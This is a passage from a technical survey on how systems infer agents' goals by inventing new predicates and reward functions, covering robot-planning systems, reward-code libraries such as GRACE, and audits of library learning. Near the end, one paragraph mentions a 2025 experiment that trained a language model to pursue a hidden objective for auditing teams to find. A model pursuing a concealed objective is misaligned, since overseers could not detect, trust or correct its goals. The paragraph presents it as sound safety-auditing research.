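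To collect data, SkillWrapper prompts a foundation model (here GPT-5, a large pretrained model that can answer questions about text and images) to propose sequences of skills. SkillWrapper then gives each sequence two scores. The first is higher if its current model of the skills predicts a useful mixture of successes and failures, such as half of each. The second is higher if the sequence contains pairs of consecutive skills that the robot has rarely tried. SkillWrapper discards any sequence that another beats on both scores and picks one of the rest at random.

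Two kinds of evidence lead it to invent a predicate, and each consists of a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill:

- The current model predicts that both attempts will succeed.
- Both attempts appear to change the world in the same way.

The corridor can illustrate the first kind. Suppose the vocabulary lacked `has-key`, and a robot tried the door once with the key and once without. Both attempts would start from the same description, so the model would have to predict the same outcome for both. The second kind matters for skills that nothing else depends on, such as spreading peanut butter. If no predicate describes the bread, success and failure both seem to change nothing.

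SkillWrapper shows the foundation model the contrasting pair and asks for a predicate that distinguishes them. The model returns a label in words, and the system uses that label to ask the model whether the predicate holds in an image.

The pair only suggests the predicate. To decide whether to keep it, SkillWrapper adds it provisionally, learns new descriptions of the skills, and checks them against every attempt so far. Each successful attempt should fit at least one description, and no failed attempt should fit any. A similar test covers the effects. The predicate stays if the score on these tests exceeds a threshold. This guards against predicates that separate two pictures by an accidental difference, such as the lighting, since they would usually do badly on the other attempts.

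In the last step, the system groups successful attempts by what changed and writes one description per group. Each description's preconditions are the predicates that were true before every attempt in the group.

Yang and colleagues prove that once the system has resolved all the contrasting pairs it identified, its model agrees with every observed attempt. The proof assumes that, for each pair, the foundation model eventually proposes a predicate that resolves it. They also prove that the error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but this theorem requires correct labels and a finite class of models fixed in advance. So neither theorem guarantees that the system will find a predicate that the foundation model never proposes.

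They tested the system in a simulated kitchen with five skills and 50 planning problems. Ten of the problems were impossible, and the right response to those was to return no plan. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved over five runs.

| Source of the predicates | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, who also described the skills | 81.0 | 58.1 | 100 |
| The simulator's own predicates | 79.0 | 22.0 | 42.0 |
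| SkillWrapper | 74.0 | 40.0 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper without the two exploration scores | 76.0 | 24.0 | 80.0 |
| Foundation model shown all the images at once | 23.3 | 1.7 | 63.3 |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4.0 | 0 | 100 |

The fifth row is the most informative comparison. It uses the same foundation model and exploration, but the model proposes predicates in batches from all the images instead of from contrasting pairs. This version solved 23 per cent of the easy problems, against 74 per cent for the full system. Random exploration got a perfect score on the impossible problems mainly because it found hardly any plans at all.

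The simulator's own predicates describe every state unambiguously. They still did worse on the hard problems than the predicates SkillWrapper invented, though their results varied a lot between runs. A vocabulary can therefore be expressive enough for a task and still be a poor basis for planning. On a real two-armed robot, where some mistakes were irreversible, SkillWrapper overtook all the baselines within five rounds of learning.

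### Code, delays and trained classifiers

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) writes each predicate as a short Python program that can query a vision-language model. The program for "the robot is holding the block" first checks the position of the fingers and returns false if the hand is open. Otherwise it crops the image to the block and the robot and asks the model whether the robot is holding the block. Other predicates are computed only from existing ones. For example, a block counts as on a plate if it is directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate. The language thus gains from both cases in which replacement fails, since the first predicate uses raw data and the second is recursive.

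VisualPredicator starts with the predicates used in its tasks' goals. It gets new ones by showing the model states where a skill succeeded or failed, by showing the model snapshots from before or after a successful skill, and by asking the model to extend the existing predicates without any data. A search then uses a score to add candidates one at a time. Early on, the score depends on how accurately the outcomes of skills can be predicted and on how few predicates are used. After the robot has solved enough tasks, the score measures how well the predicates support planning.

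The researchers tested the system on five kinds of simulated task, such as making coffee and balancing a beam, with 5 to 20 training tasks for each. The 50 test tasks per run had more objects and harder goals. They report near-perfect success rates, similar to those of predicates written by hand. A version limited to standard object features, such as position, could not reliably determine whether a jug was inside the coffee machine or which blocks were too heavy to lift. That version also lacked predicates computed from other predicates, so the comparison does not isolate the value of looking at the image.

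In these systems, the world changes only when the robot acts. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen et al., 2025) adds processes that run by themselves, such as a kettle that boils after the robot switches it on. Each process has conditions, an effect and a random delay. A language model suggests predicates and candidate conditions, and the system chooses among the candidates by Bayesian scoring, with a prior that favours short descriptions. Without these suggestions, a single process could have up to $2^{50}$ possible sets of conditions.

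After one or two demonstrations and at most three rounds of practice, ExoPredicator solved nearly all the test tasks in three of five simulated environments and over 80 per cent in the other two. One failure came in a task about boiling water, where it learned that water spills if the tap is running with nothing under it, but not that water also spills if the jug is already full. The system learns one process for each kind of change, and all the conditions of a process must hold at once, which probably makes an effect with two alternative causes hard to learn. The language model may well have contained the fact that full jugs overflow, but the learned model still did not include it.

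SkillWrapper and VisualPredicator rely on a pretrained model to recognise what their predicates describe. UniPred, the system presented in Wang, Li and colleagues' *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025), instead trains a small neural classifier for each predicate. A language model predicts the predicate's effect pattern, which records whether each skill makes the predicate true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. For instance, "the hand is empty" becomes false when the robot picks something up, becomes true when it puts something down, and stays the same when it pushes a box.

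The pattern replaces labelled examples. UniPred trains the classifier on demonstrations so that its output changes where the pattern requires a change and stays constant everywhere else. If the pattern is wrong, no classifier can satisfy it well, and the training error stays high. UniPred converts this error into a score between 0 and 100 and returns it to the language model, which proposes a better pattern. A final search selects the predicates most useful for planning.

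Wang and colleagues compared UniPred with an earlier method, IVNTR, which trains classifiers in the same way but searches for patterns without a language model. The table gives test success rates (per cent) and total learning times.

| Simulated task | UniPred | IVNTR |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2 (20 minutes) | 94.0 (85 minutes) |
| Blocks | 81.6 (68 minutes) | 73.2 (216 minutes) |
| Tools | 100 (196 minutes) | 100 (753 minutes) |

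The language model mainly saved time, and it was not sufficient by itself. When the researchers used only its first set of proposals, without further rounds, average test success over four tasks fell from 94.2 to 25.0 per cent.

UniPred also planned from real photographs, with 20 demonstrations per task. It found correct plans for 92 per cent of new table-cleaning tasks and 98 per cent of new tasks that involved retrieving objects from clutter. Pix2Pred, a rival system that relies on a vision-language model to recognise predicates, managed 33 and 18 per cent, even when given a correct set of predicates. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and newer ones would probably recognise more. UniPred's remaining failures on the physical robot came mainly from classifiers that made mistakes in states unlike the demonstrations. Such mistakes matter for goals because an observer uses an inferred goal to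 predict what an agent will do in new situations.

All four systems evaluate a predicate by how well it helps predict or plan the robot's own actions. VisualPredicator and UniPred receive the goal predicates from their designers, and SkillWrapper receives its goals as states to reach. None of them infers what another agent wants.

### When no reward feature explains the behaviour

In 2020, Andreea Bobu and her co-workers published a test for the corresponding problem with goals, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot arm learns from people who push it to correct its movements. Its reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as height above the table. If a person pushes the arm away from something that no feature describes, an ordinary learner will still adjust the weights to fit the push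 and learn a preference the person doesn't have.

Their remedy uses $\beta$, the number from the first section that sets how reliably an agent acts on its goal. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and co-workers estimate it together with the weights. The estimate is high if some combination of the features explains the push, and low if none does, because the push then looks like noise. When the estimate is low, the robot changes the weights only slightly, since its features may be at fault rather than the person.

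In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), the robot asks for help when its confidence is low. The person guides the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, and a neural network that takes the raw state as input learns to give higher values to earlier points on this path. The robot adds the network to its features and infers the weights again. Experiments with a seven-jointed arm and a study with people in simulation showed that this took less data than learning a whole reward function from demonstrations, and that the resulting rewards generalised better. In later papers, the group had robots learn several features before combining them, and asked people which movements seemed similar.

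Guiding the arm works only if the person doing it knows what the robot has missed, which they usually do. An observer studying a trained system has nobody to ask, because its developers may be wrong about its goal, which is why the system is being studied.

### A failure trigger in the corridor

In the corridor, `at-coin` explains every step of the agent's two training walks. No prediction fails, so neither SkillWrapper's triggers nor a reliability test gives any reason to invent a predicate. Those triggers can fire only after somebody moves the coin to cell 1.

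It may not fire even then. Under `at-coin`, all 16 steps of the first two walks lead towards the goal and all eight steps of the third lead away, so the agent's estimated reliability falls from 16 out of 16 to 16 out of 24. This drop would be a clear warning if `at-coin` were the only goal on the list, but `door-open` is also there. It explains the first four steps of each walk and makes no prediction about the last four, so the agent's estimated reliability under `door-open` is 12 out of 12. A test based only on the best goal's reliability would therefore not detect a problem.

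The observer has to check the steps where the goal favors neither direction. According to `door-open`, the agent is equally likely to go left or right after opening the door, but all 12 of these steps went right. Under that goal, the probability of this is $2^{-12}$, or 1 in 4,096. Comparing the walks with the best goal's predictions would therefore show that something is missing.

Suppose it does, and the observer shows a foundation model pictures of the walks and asks what the agent was after. Likely suggestions include "reach the right wall", "reach cell 10" and "get as far as possible from where it started". All three predict the same steps in all three walks, so the observer can't tell them apart by scoring them on the whole record. A longer corridor would distinguish reaching the wall from reaching cell 10, and a start in cell 9 would distinguish both from getting as far as possible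 from the start. The observer therefore has to vary the environment twice, once to discover that a goal is missing and again to find out which one it is.

A person who teaches the feature faces the same ambiguity. If they lead the robot from cell 10 to cell 1, the ten states give 45 ordered pairs to learn from. But nearness to the right wall decreases along this path exactly as distance from the left wall does.

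### What still limits an invented primitive

Every new predicate depends on what the sensors record. VisualPredicator could learn which blocks were too heavy because they were white marble, and colour is visible in an image. If they had looked like the others, no classifier could have identified them from a single image, though a record of failed attempts to lift them might have been enough.

The classifiers' inputs also limit what the predicates can express. SkillWrapper's predicates take one state at a time, so they have the same limitation with the two junctions as a Markov reward function. VisualPredicator's questions to the model also include the previous action and image, which adds one step of memory. Python code could process the whole history, but only if the designers passed it in.

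Whether these systems gain expressive power also depends on what we count as the starting language. If it consists of the named predicates, then "at the right wall" is new. But if it already includes the camera images, Python and queries to a vision-language model, the designers' language could express the goal from the beginning, and invention only extended what the system could express in practice. Both descriptions are correct, but the second takes into account that the designers chose the camera.

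The limit that experiments show most clearly is that a system can only gain predicates its proposer suggests. Without carefully designed prompts, Pix2Pred never suggested a predicate for an empty hand, which any plan to pick something up requires. A method like IVNTR doesn't depend on a language model's suggestions, because it can search effect patterns that have no name in any human language. With UniPred's final selection step, it did almost as well as UniPred on the real photographs, with 90 and 96 per cent of new tasks solved. But each skill can make a predicate true, make it false or leave it unchanged, so there are 59,049 patterns to search for ten skills and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

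## What have systems that grow libraries of reward functions achieved?

Several recent systems deal with goals more directly than the robot planners in the previous section. In each, a language model writes reward functions as Python code, and the system keeps the useful pieces for later. One, Apple's GRACE, infers rewards from demonstrations. The others make up goals for an agent to learn, or write rewards for goals that people describe in words.

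### Reward code from demonstrations

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) starts from two sets of recordings, one of an expert doing a task and one of an agent acting at random. A language model reads samples from both sets and writes an initial population of reward functions. Each is a Python function that takes a state and returns a number that should be high for the expert's states and low for the random agent's.

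An evolutionary search then improves the population. In each generation, it draws functions at random, favouring good ones, and gives the language model each function's code, some states the function scored incorrectly, and the values it returned for them. The model writes a corrected version, and the search keeps the best of the old and new functions. An optional stage trains an agent on the best reward function so far and adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples. This can expose a function that gives high rewards for something other than the task.

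The search ranks functions by their fitness:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_e}\left[\log D_r(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_n}\left[\log(1 - D_r(s))\right], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{\exp(r(s))}{\exp(r(s)) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $S_e$ is the set of expert states, $S_n$ is the set of negative states, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent's policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. We can read $D_r(s)$ as an estimate of the probability that a state came from the expert. If $\pi$ is 1/2 everywhere, a reward function that returns 0 for every state has a fitness of about –1.5. One that returns 5 for every expert state and –5 for every other state has a fitness of about –0.02, close to the maximum of 0.

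On the corridor's training walks, a function that returns 5 when the agent is on the coin would have the same fitness as one that returns 5 when the agent is at the right wall, so fitness would give GRACE no basis for choosing the wall function.

Most of the evidence comes from BabyAI, a set of small grid mazes in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues collected about 500 expert and 500 random trajectories for each of 20 levels. They used eight of each kind per level to search for reward functions and tested the resulting functions on the rest. The functions scored every expert state above every negative state on all 20 levels. The researchers report this as a fitness of 1.0, which must be an accuracy, since their fitness formula cannot exceed 0.

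This result is weaker than it sounds because the negative examples were easy to tell from the expert ones. A random agent rarely gets far with a task, so almost any sign of progress separates it from an expert. The test on Android phones was even easier because the expert examples came from the Clock app and the negative ones from other apps, such as Calculator and Calendar. A function that only recognised the Clock app would have separated them.

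A more informative test is to train new agents on the inferred rewards and see whether they do the original task. The table gives success rates (per cent) for some of the levels. The last column is for GAIL, an older method that learns a neural network in place of a reward function. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per level, compared with eight for GRACE.

| Level | True reward | GRACE's reward | GAIL |
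|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| Open a door at a given location | 39 | 100 | 40 |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Move two balls to opposite rooms (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79 | 35 | 20 |
| One reward function for many levels | 95 | 92 | 31 |

GRACE's reward sometimes worked better than the true one. The true reward comes only on success, whereas GRACE's functions often give partial credit for getting closer, which makes learning easier. An agent's success rate therefore depends on both whether the inferred goal is right and how easy the reward is to learn from. In the task with two balls, agents failed even with the true reward, so the experiment cannot show whether the inferred goal was right.

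Sapora and colleagues examined some of the code. In the ball task, GRACE sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever it dropped them. In the two-door task, it often ignored the order in which the agent should open the doors. They say that one relevant negative example would fix such errors, as would treating everything the trained agent does as negative. An observer who doesn't know what went wrong can't supply that example and would have to use the second method, which also labels the agent's correct runs as failures.

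The researchers wrote the three new levels themselves, so that the language model could not have seen them in public code. In one, the agent has to find a key in a room with several doors of different colours and open the door that matches the key. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time with the true reward and only 35 per cent with GRACE's, although GRACE's function had separated expert from random states perfectly. A reward for opening any door would produce this pattern, because every demonstration ends with an open door and random agents seldom open one. This is the only new level that most agents could learn with the true reward, so it is the only real test of an unfamiliar goal.

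### What GRACE's library contains

GRACE can also write one reward function that covers many levels and takes the agent's instruction as well as the grid as input. In this setting, Sapora and colleagues found that the search created many modules (separate functions or classes) in the early generations, but after generation 10 it created far fewer and mostly reused existing ones. A module called `Goal`, which summarises a set of goals, was used little until the language model reorganised the code at generation 30, and heavily after that. A function that finds the agent's position was reused at least five times.

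The language model adds code mainly to fix a function's errors in scoring states, so we should expect it to add less as the errors run out. Reuse of this kind is also normal in any well-organised program, and nearly every reward depends on where the agent is. The counts show that GRACE builds something like a library, but Sapora and colleagues did not compare it with a version that wrote each reward from scratch, so we can't tell how much the library helped.

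One of their examples shows the vocabulary growing. An early program could parse instructions about balls and keys but treated anything else as a key. Ten generations later, after the search had shown the language model the mistakes, the program handled boxes too. This was a useful gain in reach, since the grid had always represented boxes by a code number that Python could have tested for.

Readable code also lets people check what was inferred, which is one of GRACE's main attractions, but the comments in the code need checking too. Sapora and colleagues print a reward function for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. According to the comments, it gives a bonus when two of the sensor readings are negative and a penalty when they are positive. But for a reading $x$, the code adds $2\min(0, x)$ and subtracts $2\max(0, x)$, which comes to $-2|x|$. The function therefore penalises negative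 readings as much as positive ones and favours readings near zero. Someone who read only the comments would misunderstand the inferred reward, much as LILO's mistaken descriptions could mislead a reader.

### Inventing goals instead of inferring them

*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) grows a library of goals for an agent to learn, without demonstrations or a specified task. Each goal is a Python program with two parts. One tests whether the agent has succeeded. The other lists the conditions that must hold before the agent can try, and names an earlier program to call if a condition fails.

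For example, in Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft, crafting a stone pickaxe requires wood, stone and a nearby crafting table. If the agent has wood but no stone, the program for crafting the pickaxe calls the program for mining stone. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, so if the agent doesn't have one, that program calls the program for making it. The chain ends at a goal the agent can attempt immediately, and the agent gets a reward for achieving it. The system repeats this at every step of the game, so the agent only has to learn the part that is new.

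To enlarge the library, a language model reads the existing programs, the game's source code and earlier failed proposals, then proposes new goals. A second call to the model writes these goals as code, and a third chooses up to two that are correct, feasible and different from the existing goals. The system then trains a copy of the agent on the enlarged library. It keeps a new goal only if the agent's success rate at it rises by at least 0.05 during this training.

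The learnability test keeps out goals that the agent cannot make progress on, but it also makes the vocabulary depend on what this agent can learn. An observer who used the library to interpret other agents would have no reward function for any goal the first agent failed to learn in the time allowed. The judge also shapes the vocabulary, because its standard for novelty comes from human writing.

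On the standard version of Craftax, Bornemann and colleagues measured success on 22 achievements that the game's designers had defined, after removing every mention of them from the material given to the system. They matched each achievement to the discovered goal whose name was closest in meaning. The median success rate was 94.8 per cent and the mean was 67.2 per cent. The highest median and mean from two earlier goal-inventing systems were 15.8 and 39.8 per cent.

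CODE-SHARP also tested what calling earlier programs contributes. For each goal, a language model wrote a flat program listing every step in order, with the same name and the same test for success. With these flat programs, the median fell to 38.9 per cent and the mean to 44.2. CODE-SHARP's programs never call themselves, even indirectly, so by the replacement argument their hierarchy adds no expressive power. The flat programs still did worse because their fixed sequence could not adapt to the agent's situation, and because the language model made more mistakes when it had to write out every step.

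In a longer run on an extended version of the game, the system discovered about 90 goals on average. An agent trained only on these goals then attempted four sets of difficult tasks, with a language model choosing which goals to pursue. It scored 50.5, compared with 47.9 for an agent trained on the game's own rewards and then on each set of tasks.

CODE-SHARP wrote some goals that nobody had asked for. In the dark mines, for example, one goal was to move to the edge of the lit area and another was to place a torch there. An agent that alternates between them explores the mine. A designer could easily leave such goals off a list. But the scores count only achievements that people defined, so a new goal raises the score only if it helps an agent reach one of them.

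The system usually had the game's source code, which defines every variable that a goal could mention. In a simulated kitchen, it had only a description of the starting state, and it reached a median of 66.7 per cent on 98 achievements that the researchers wrote. According to Bornemann and colleagues, performance with so little information depends heavily on what the language model already knows about such environments.

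### Libraries for goals that people supply

In *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people supply the goal as a task description, and the system also receives a score for how well a trained robot performs. A language model writes a pool of small reward modules, each for one aspect of the task, and the reward is a weighted sum of some of them. After each round of training, the model can add, delete or rewrite modules. The system weights each module partly by the language model's judgment and partly by how closely the module's reward tracked the robot's performance. If every new version of the pool does much worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

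Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with two systems that rewrite the whole reward function each time, giving MLREF 81 training runs and each of the others 80. On average, MLREF did 25.2 per cent better than the stronger of the two on seven locomotion tasks and 6.6 per cent better on ten manipulation tasks, but another system had the best result on eight of the manipulation tasks.

In a test of the pool's value, removing it cut average performance on three tasks to 73.2 per cent of the full system's. Nearly all of the loss came from one task, stacking blocks, where results varied widely between runs. On the other two, the version without a pool reached 92 and 100 per cent. This shows that stored reward components can help in some tasks, but it does not bear directly on goal inference. Each module depends only on the current state and action, so a weighted sum of modules is still a Markov reward.

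A different approach is to build a vocabulary of events. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) starts from recordings of simulated physics, such as billiard shots, and a list of labels, such as "cushion rebound", written by people or a language model. For each label, an evolutionary search finds a program that detects when the event occurs. A separate language model can then turn a goal in English, such as potting the nine-ball without touching a cushion, into a reward program that combines detectors with logical and temporal operators.

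The search gives a detector a high score if it responds similarly to physically similar recordings and adds something the library lacks. It subtracts penalties for long or slow code. The score doesn't measure whether a detector matches its label. Memery and Subr found high-scoring detectors with arbitrary speed thresholds, and they warn that the score is useful for ranking candidates but is not a complete measure of quality.

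The novelty term would cause trouble in the corridor because a detector for the right wall would look redundant, firing at exactly the same moments as `at-coin` on the training walks. The detector would look new only after somebody moved the coin.

The libraries help language models reason about physics. With 12 detectors per environment, one model's success at potting the nine-ball rose from 49 per cent with images alone to 86 per cent with human labels and 87 per cent with labels from a language model. On another set of puzzles, human labels did slightly better than the language model's (55.5 against 51.6 per cent). But these tests measure detecting and combining named events, not working out an agent's goal.

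The table compares the four systems. "Inputs" are what a new primitive can use.

| System | Starting vocabulary and inputs | Source of new primitives | Infers goals from behaviour? | Any goal outside the designers' list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Python; full grid, screen contents or joint readings | Language model correcting its errors | Yes | Three new levels, but Python could express them from the start |
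| CODE-SHARP | Python; game state, usually with source code | Language model proposing, judging and revising | No, it invents them | Yes, but scoring used human-defined achievements |
| MLREF | Python; simulator variables and a task description | Language model, guided by training results | No, people supply them | No |
| Pattern detectors | Labels in words; Python; raw recordings | Evolutionary search for each label | No, people supply them | No, a person or language model named each event |

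Of the four systems, only GRACE infers goals, and none of the experiments tested whether a system could find a goal that its starting language provably could not express. All four use Python, so they could already express any goal that depends on the available inputs, provided the language model thought of it and found the right code.

### Do systems use the libraries they build?

A system can improve as its library grows without the library being the cause. DreamCoder was tested against baselines that memorised whole solutions, which made it easier to tell whether the library helped. Many later systems that build libraries with language models had weaker comparisons. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) audited two such systems in mathematics by looking for reuse in their output.

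LEGO-Prover turns mathematical proofs written in English into formal proofs that a computer can check. It saves lemmas (small proven results) for use in later problems. According to its published results, it learned over 20,000 lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined the logs of the final attempts on the problems it had solved. In these attempts, the language model was shown only 1,233 of the lemmas, about 6 per cent, and exactly one lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two problems. They also searched for lemma names, in case the model had changed the wording. Six names appeared in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

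In a test for indirect benefits, each problem had its own library, so nothing learned on one problem could help with another. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original. The test used only 12 problems and two runs, and a library shared between 12 problems has few chances to be useful.

The other system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions. For each question it writes 15 programs and submits the most common answer. Five programs ignore the library, five create a new function for it, and five use a function from it. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE on 3,201 questions, the final libraries contained 15 learned functions. Correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice). They then stopped the system from using its library but let it write the same number of programs per question.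 Accuracy improved in three of the four subjects, and the improvement was statistically significant in two. In geometry it fell slightly, although the geometry library contained only import statements, which load existing Python packages.

The original comparison gave TroVE more attempts per question than plain prompting. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave both methods 15 attempts. Plain prompting's accuracy rose from the originally reported 12 per cent to 24 per cent, above the 22 per cent they measured for TroVE. They also found that TroVE's code chose among its answers differently from the published description. Correcting this raised TroVE's accuracy to 25 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement over plain prompting.

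LEGO-Prover had a similar advantage. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, which prompts a model to write the formal proof without a library. LEGO-Prover's attempts cost about six times as much, and 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini, mostly because other processes were writing and revising lemmas at the same time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The rows use different subsets of the test problems, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

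| Language model | No library | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

The library seemed to help the two stronger models when the number of attempts was equal, but the apparent benefit disappeared when the cost was equal. A longer run of the baseline gave the same result, which makes it less likely that LEGO-Prover needed more time to build a useful library.

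The follow-up also distinguishes using a lemma once from reusing it across problems. The models could copy a lemma from the library into a proof, and 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 189 successful proofs contained one word for word. But no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems. The researchers also looked for looser reuse by measuring how many of a lemma's words they would have to change or delete for it to fit inside a proof. By this measure, proofs resembled the lemmas the model had been shown more than they resembled other lemmas. The difference vanished when they counted only lemmas that resembled the proofs of two problems. LEGO-Prover's lemmas were apparently too specific to be worth keeping.

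All of these audits concern mathematics and language models from 2025 or earlier, and their results might not generalise. In the 2024 audit, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues read some of the questions given to TroVE and tentatively concluded that the questions were too varied to share much code, and that Python's standard packages already covered what they did share. Goals may have more in common. In the corridor, six of ten agents wanted to stand at the closed door at some point. BabyAI's goals combine a few actions with a few kinds of object, so there is plenty to reuse, though mostly because the designers built the levels that way.

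Later evidence from other fields is more favourable. *VeriBase* (2026), which builds libraries of code and theorems for verifying software, counted explicit references to the library in 661 successful solutions. It found that 117 solutions referred to code in the library and 173 to theorems. These are lower bounds because they leave out abbreviated references. In one case, a function for finding the largest item in a list, learned while solving a problem about a waiting room, helped to solve another about intervals. The model GLM 5.2 ran out of time on the second problem without the library, but finished in 213 seconds with it. These results show that solutions reuse the library, though a reference to it doesn't prove that the model would have failed without it.

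Results from robotics are mixed. *SEAR* (2026) studies agents that write programs to control robots and carry their skill libraries from one task to the next. Across three sequences of tasks, the model Opus reused 202 different skills 660 times, while the other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. The most used tenth of the skills accounted for 40 to 68 per cent of all uses, and most of the libraries' contents were never used. When the researchers moved the libraries to a different simulator, two models still used them in about half of their programs, one imported skills only three times, and two did not use them at all.

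In *SEAR*, the library helped mainly on tasks that a model did badly without it. The two weakest models gained 33 and 39 points on tasks where they had scored under 50 per cent without a library, and 2 and 4 points on the rest. Part of that difference is probably due to chance, because some of the scores under 50 per cent will have been bad luck and would have improved on a second attempt anyway. For the model Kimi-k3, the library lowered performance by 26 points over the first seven tasks but raised it by 24 to 35 points from the 28th task on, so a short trial would have found the library harmful.

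For a library of goals, counting reuse is necessary but not enough, because a function for finding the agent could be reused often without making any goal easier to infer.

### A test with a planted goal

The missing experiment would give an agent a goal that the starting language cannot express, then test whether a system can grow its language enough to recover the goal from the agent's behaviour. The goal could be the right wall in the corridor, which no combination of the eight primitives can express. The system would receive the agent's walks and the raw positions from which it could build new primitives, but not the goal.

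The walks would have to include some with the coin moved. To find out what any success is due to, we would compare three systems with the same total budget for computation:

- One searches only the eight original primitives. It should fail, and if it appears to succeed there is something wrong with the test.
- One writes a goal program from the raw positions afresh for each agent, and spends the whole budget on new attempts.
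- One invents primitives and keeps them in a library for later agents.

The gap between the system without new primitives and the one that starts afresh measures the value of the extra input, and the gap between starting afresh and keeping a library measures the value of the library. The audits of TroVE and LEGO-Prover show how easily the effect of a larger budget can be mistaken for the benefit of a library.

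A library can help only if several agents have related goals. One agent might go to the right wall, another might fetch the key and then go there, and a third might open the door, go back to the key's cell and then go to the wall. Once the system has invented `at-right-wall`, the second agent's goal can be written as the three-token program `then(has-key, at-right-wall)`. If the system needs as much computation for the third agent as it needed for the first, it isn't benefiting from its library.

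We would score the inferred program by running it in new corridors of different lengths, not by reading its name. We should also include some agents whose goals the original primitives can express and others that wander at random, because a system that invents a new primitive for every agent would still recover the planted goal but could not detect when a goal is missing.

GRACE's experiments already have much of this design. The researchers knew the true reward, the system received only behaviour, and training new agents gave an independent check. A full test would also need a restricted starting language and a comparison with equal resources. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) call for a related test, using synthetic problems built from a known library to check whether a system rediscovers that library. A planted-goal test would do the same, with one item of the library deliberately chosen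 from beyond the starting vocabulary.

AI safety researchers already test investigators by planting objectives for them to find. In 2025, a group at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. The experiment shows that researchers can plant a goal in a large model and keep investigators blind to it. But the teams wrote their hypotheses in English, which has no fixed list of primitives, so their success reflects how they searched and what evidence they had. To test whether a goal language can grow, researchers would also have to prove that the original language could not express the planted goal.

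## Why do invented primitives tend to repeat favoured hypotheses, and what counters it?

A planted-goal test examines a system at one moment, but an observer who keeps a library uses it on one agent after another, so the goals inferred for earlier agents affect how the observer interprets later ones. The prior influences which goal programs the observer finds and records. The observer compresses these programs into new abstractions, which shorten similar programs and so raise their prior probability. If the first recorded goals reflect what the designers expected to see, this feedback loop can build their expectations into the vocabulary.

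### One turn of the loop

In the corridor, six of the ten inferred goals contained `and(at-door, not(door-open))`, so compression added `at-closed-door`. Now an eleventh agent arrives, and the coin is in cell 1. The agent fetches the key, walks up to the locked door, turns round without opening it and goes to the coin. Two eight-token goals predict this walk equally well:

- The visiting goal is `then(has-key, then(and(at-door, not(door-open)), at-coin))`, or "fetch the key, visit the closed door, get to the coin".
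- The keep-shut goal is `then(has-key, then(at-door, and(at-coin, not(door-open))))`, or "fetch the key, go to the door, get to the coin with the door still shut".

In the starting language, each has a prior probability of $8^{-8}$. In the enlarged language, the visiting goal needs only five tokens, so its prior rises to $9^{-5}$, a gain of $8^8/9^5$, or about 284. The keep-shut goal still needs eight tokens, and each is now one of nine symbols instead of eight, so its prior falls by a factor of $9^8/8^8$, or about 2.6. The odds between the two goals therefore change by

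$$\frac{8^8}{9^5} \times \frac{9^8}{8^8} = 9^3 = 729,$$

although nothing in the eleventh agent's behaviour favours either one.

A shorter goal, `then(has-key, then(at-door, at-coin))`, also predicts the walk. Among these three goals, it had 99.6 per cent of the probability before the abstraction, and the visiting goal had 0.2 per cent. Afterwards, both are five tokens long and have about 50 per cent each. The observer may now conclude that the agent cared whether the door was closed, though the walk gives no evidence of this. If the observer records the visiting goal, `at-closed-door` gains a seventh use. A system that learns how often each primitive occurs, as DreamCoder does, will then make `at-closed-door` even more probable.

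The shift is sometimes justified. If six of ten agents wanted to visit the closed door, the eleventh may well want to. Learning a prior from earlier cases is ordinary statistics, and a factor of 729 is reasonable if the new agent comes from the same population as the others and good evidence supports the earlier goals. The Chinese restaurant process with $\alpha = 1$ moves the odds further, by a factor of about 24,600 for two four-token subgoals, one seen six times in ten and the other never.

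Either condition can fail. Suppose the designers rewarded the ten agents for visiting the closed door. The agents' goals are then a sample of what these designers reward, so they are weak evidence about an agent that learned something its designers did not intend. The earlier goals may also depend too much on the prior. If an agent's behaviour fitted several goals and the prior determined which one was inferred, recording that goal as an observation counts the prior twice.

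### Only solved cases enter the data

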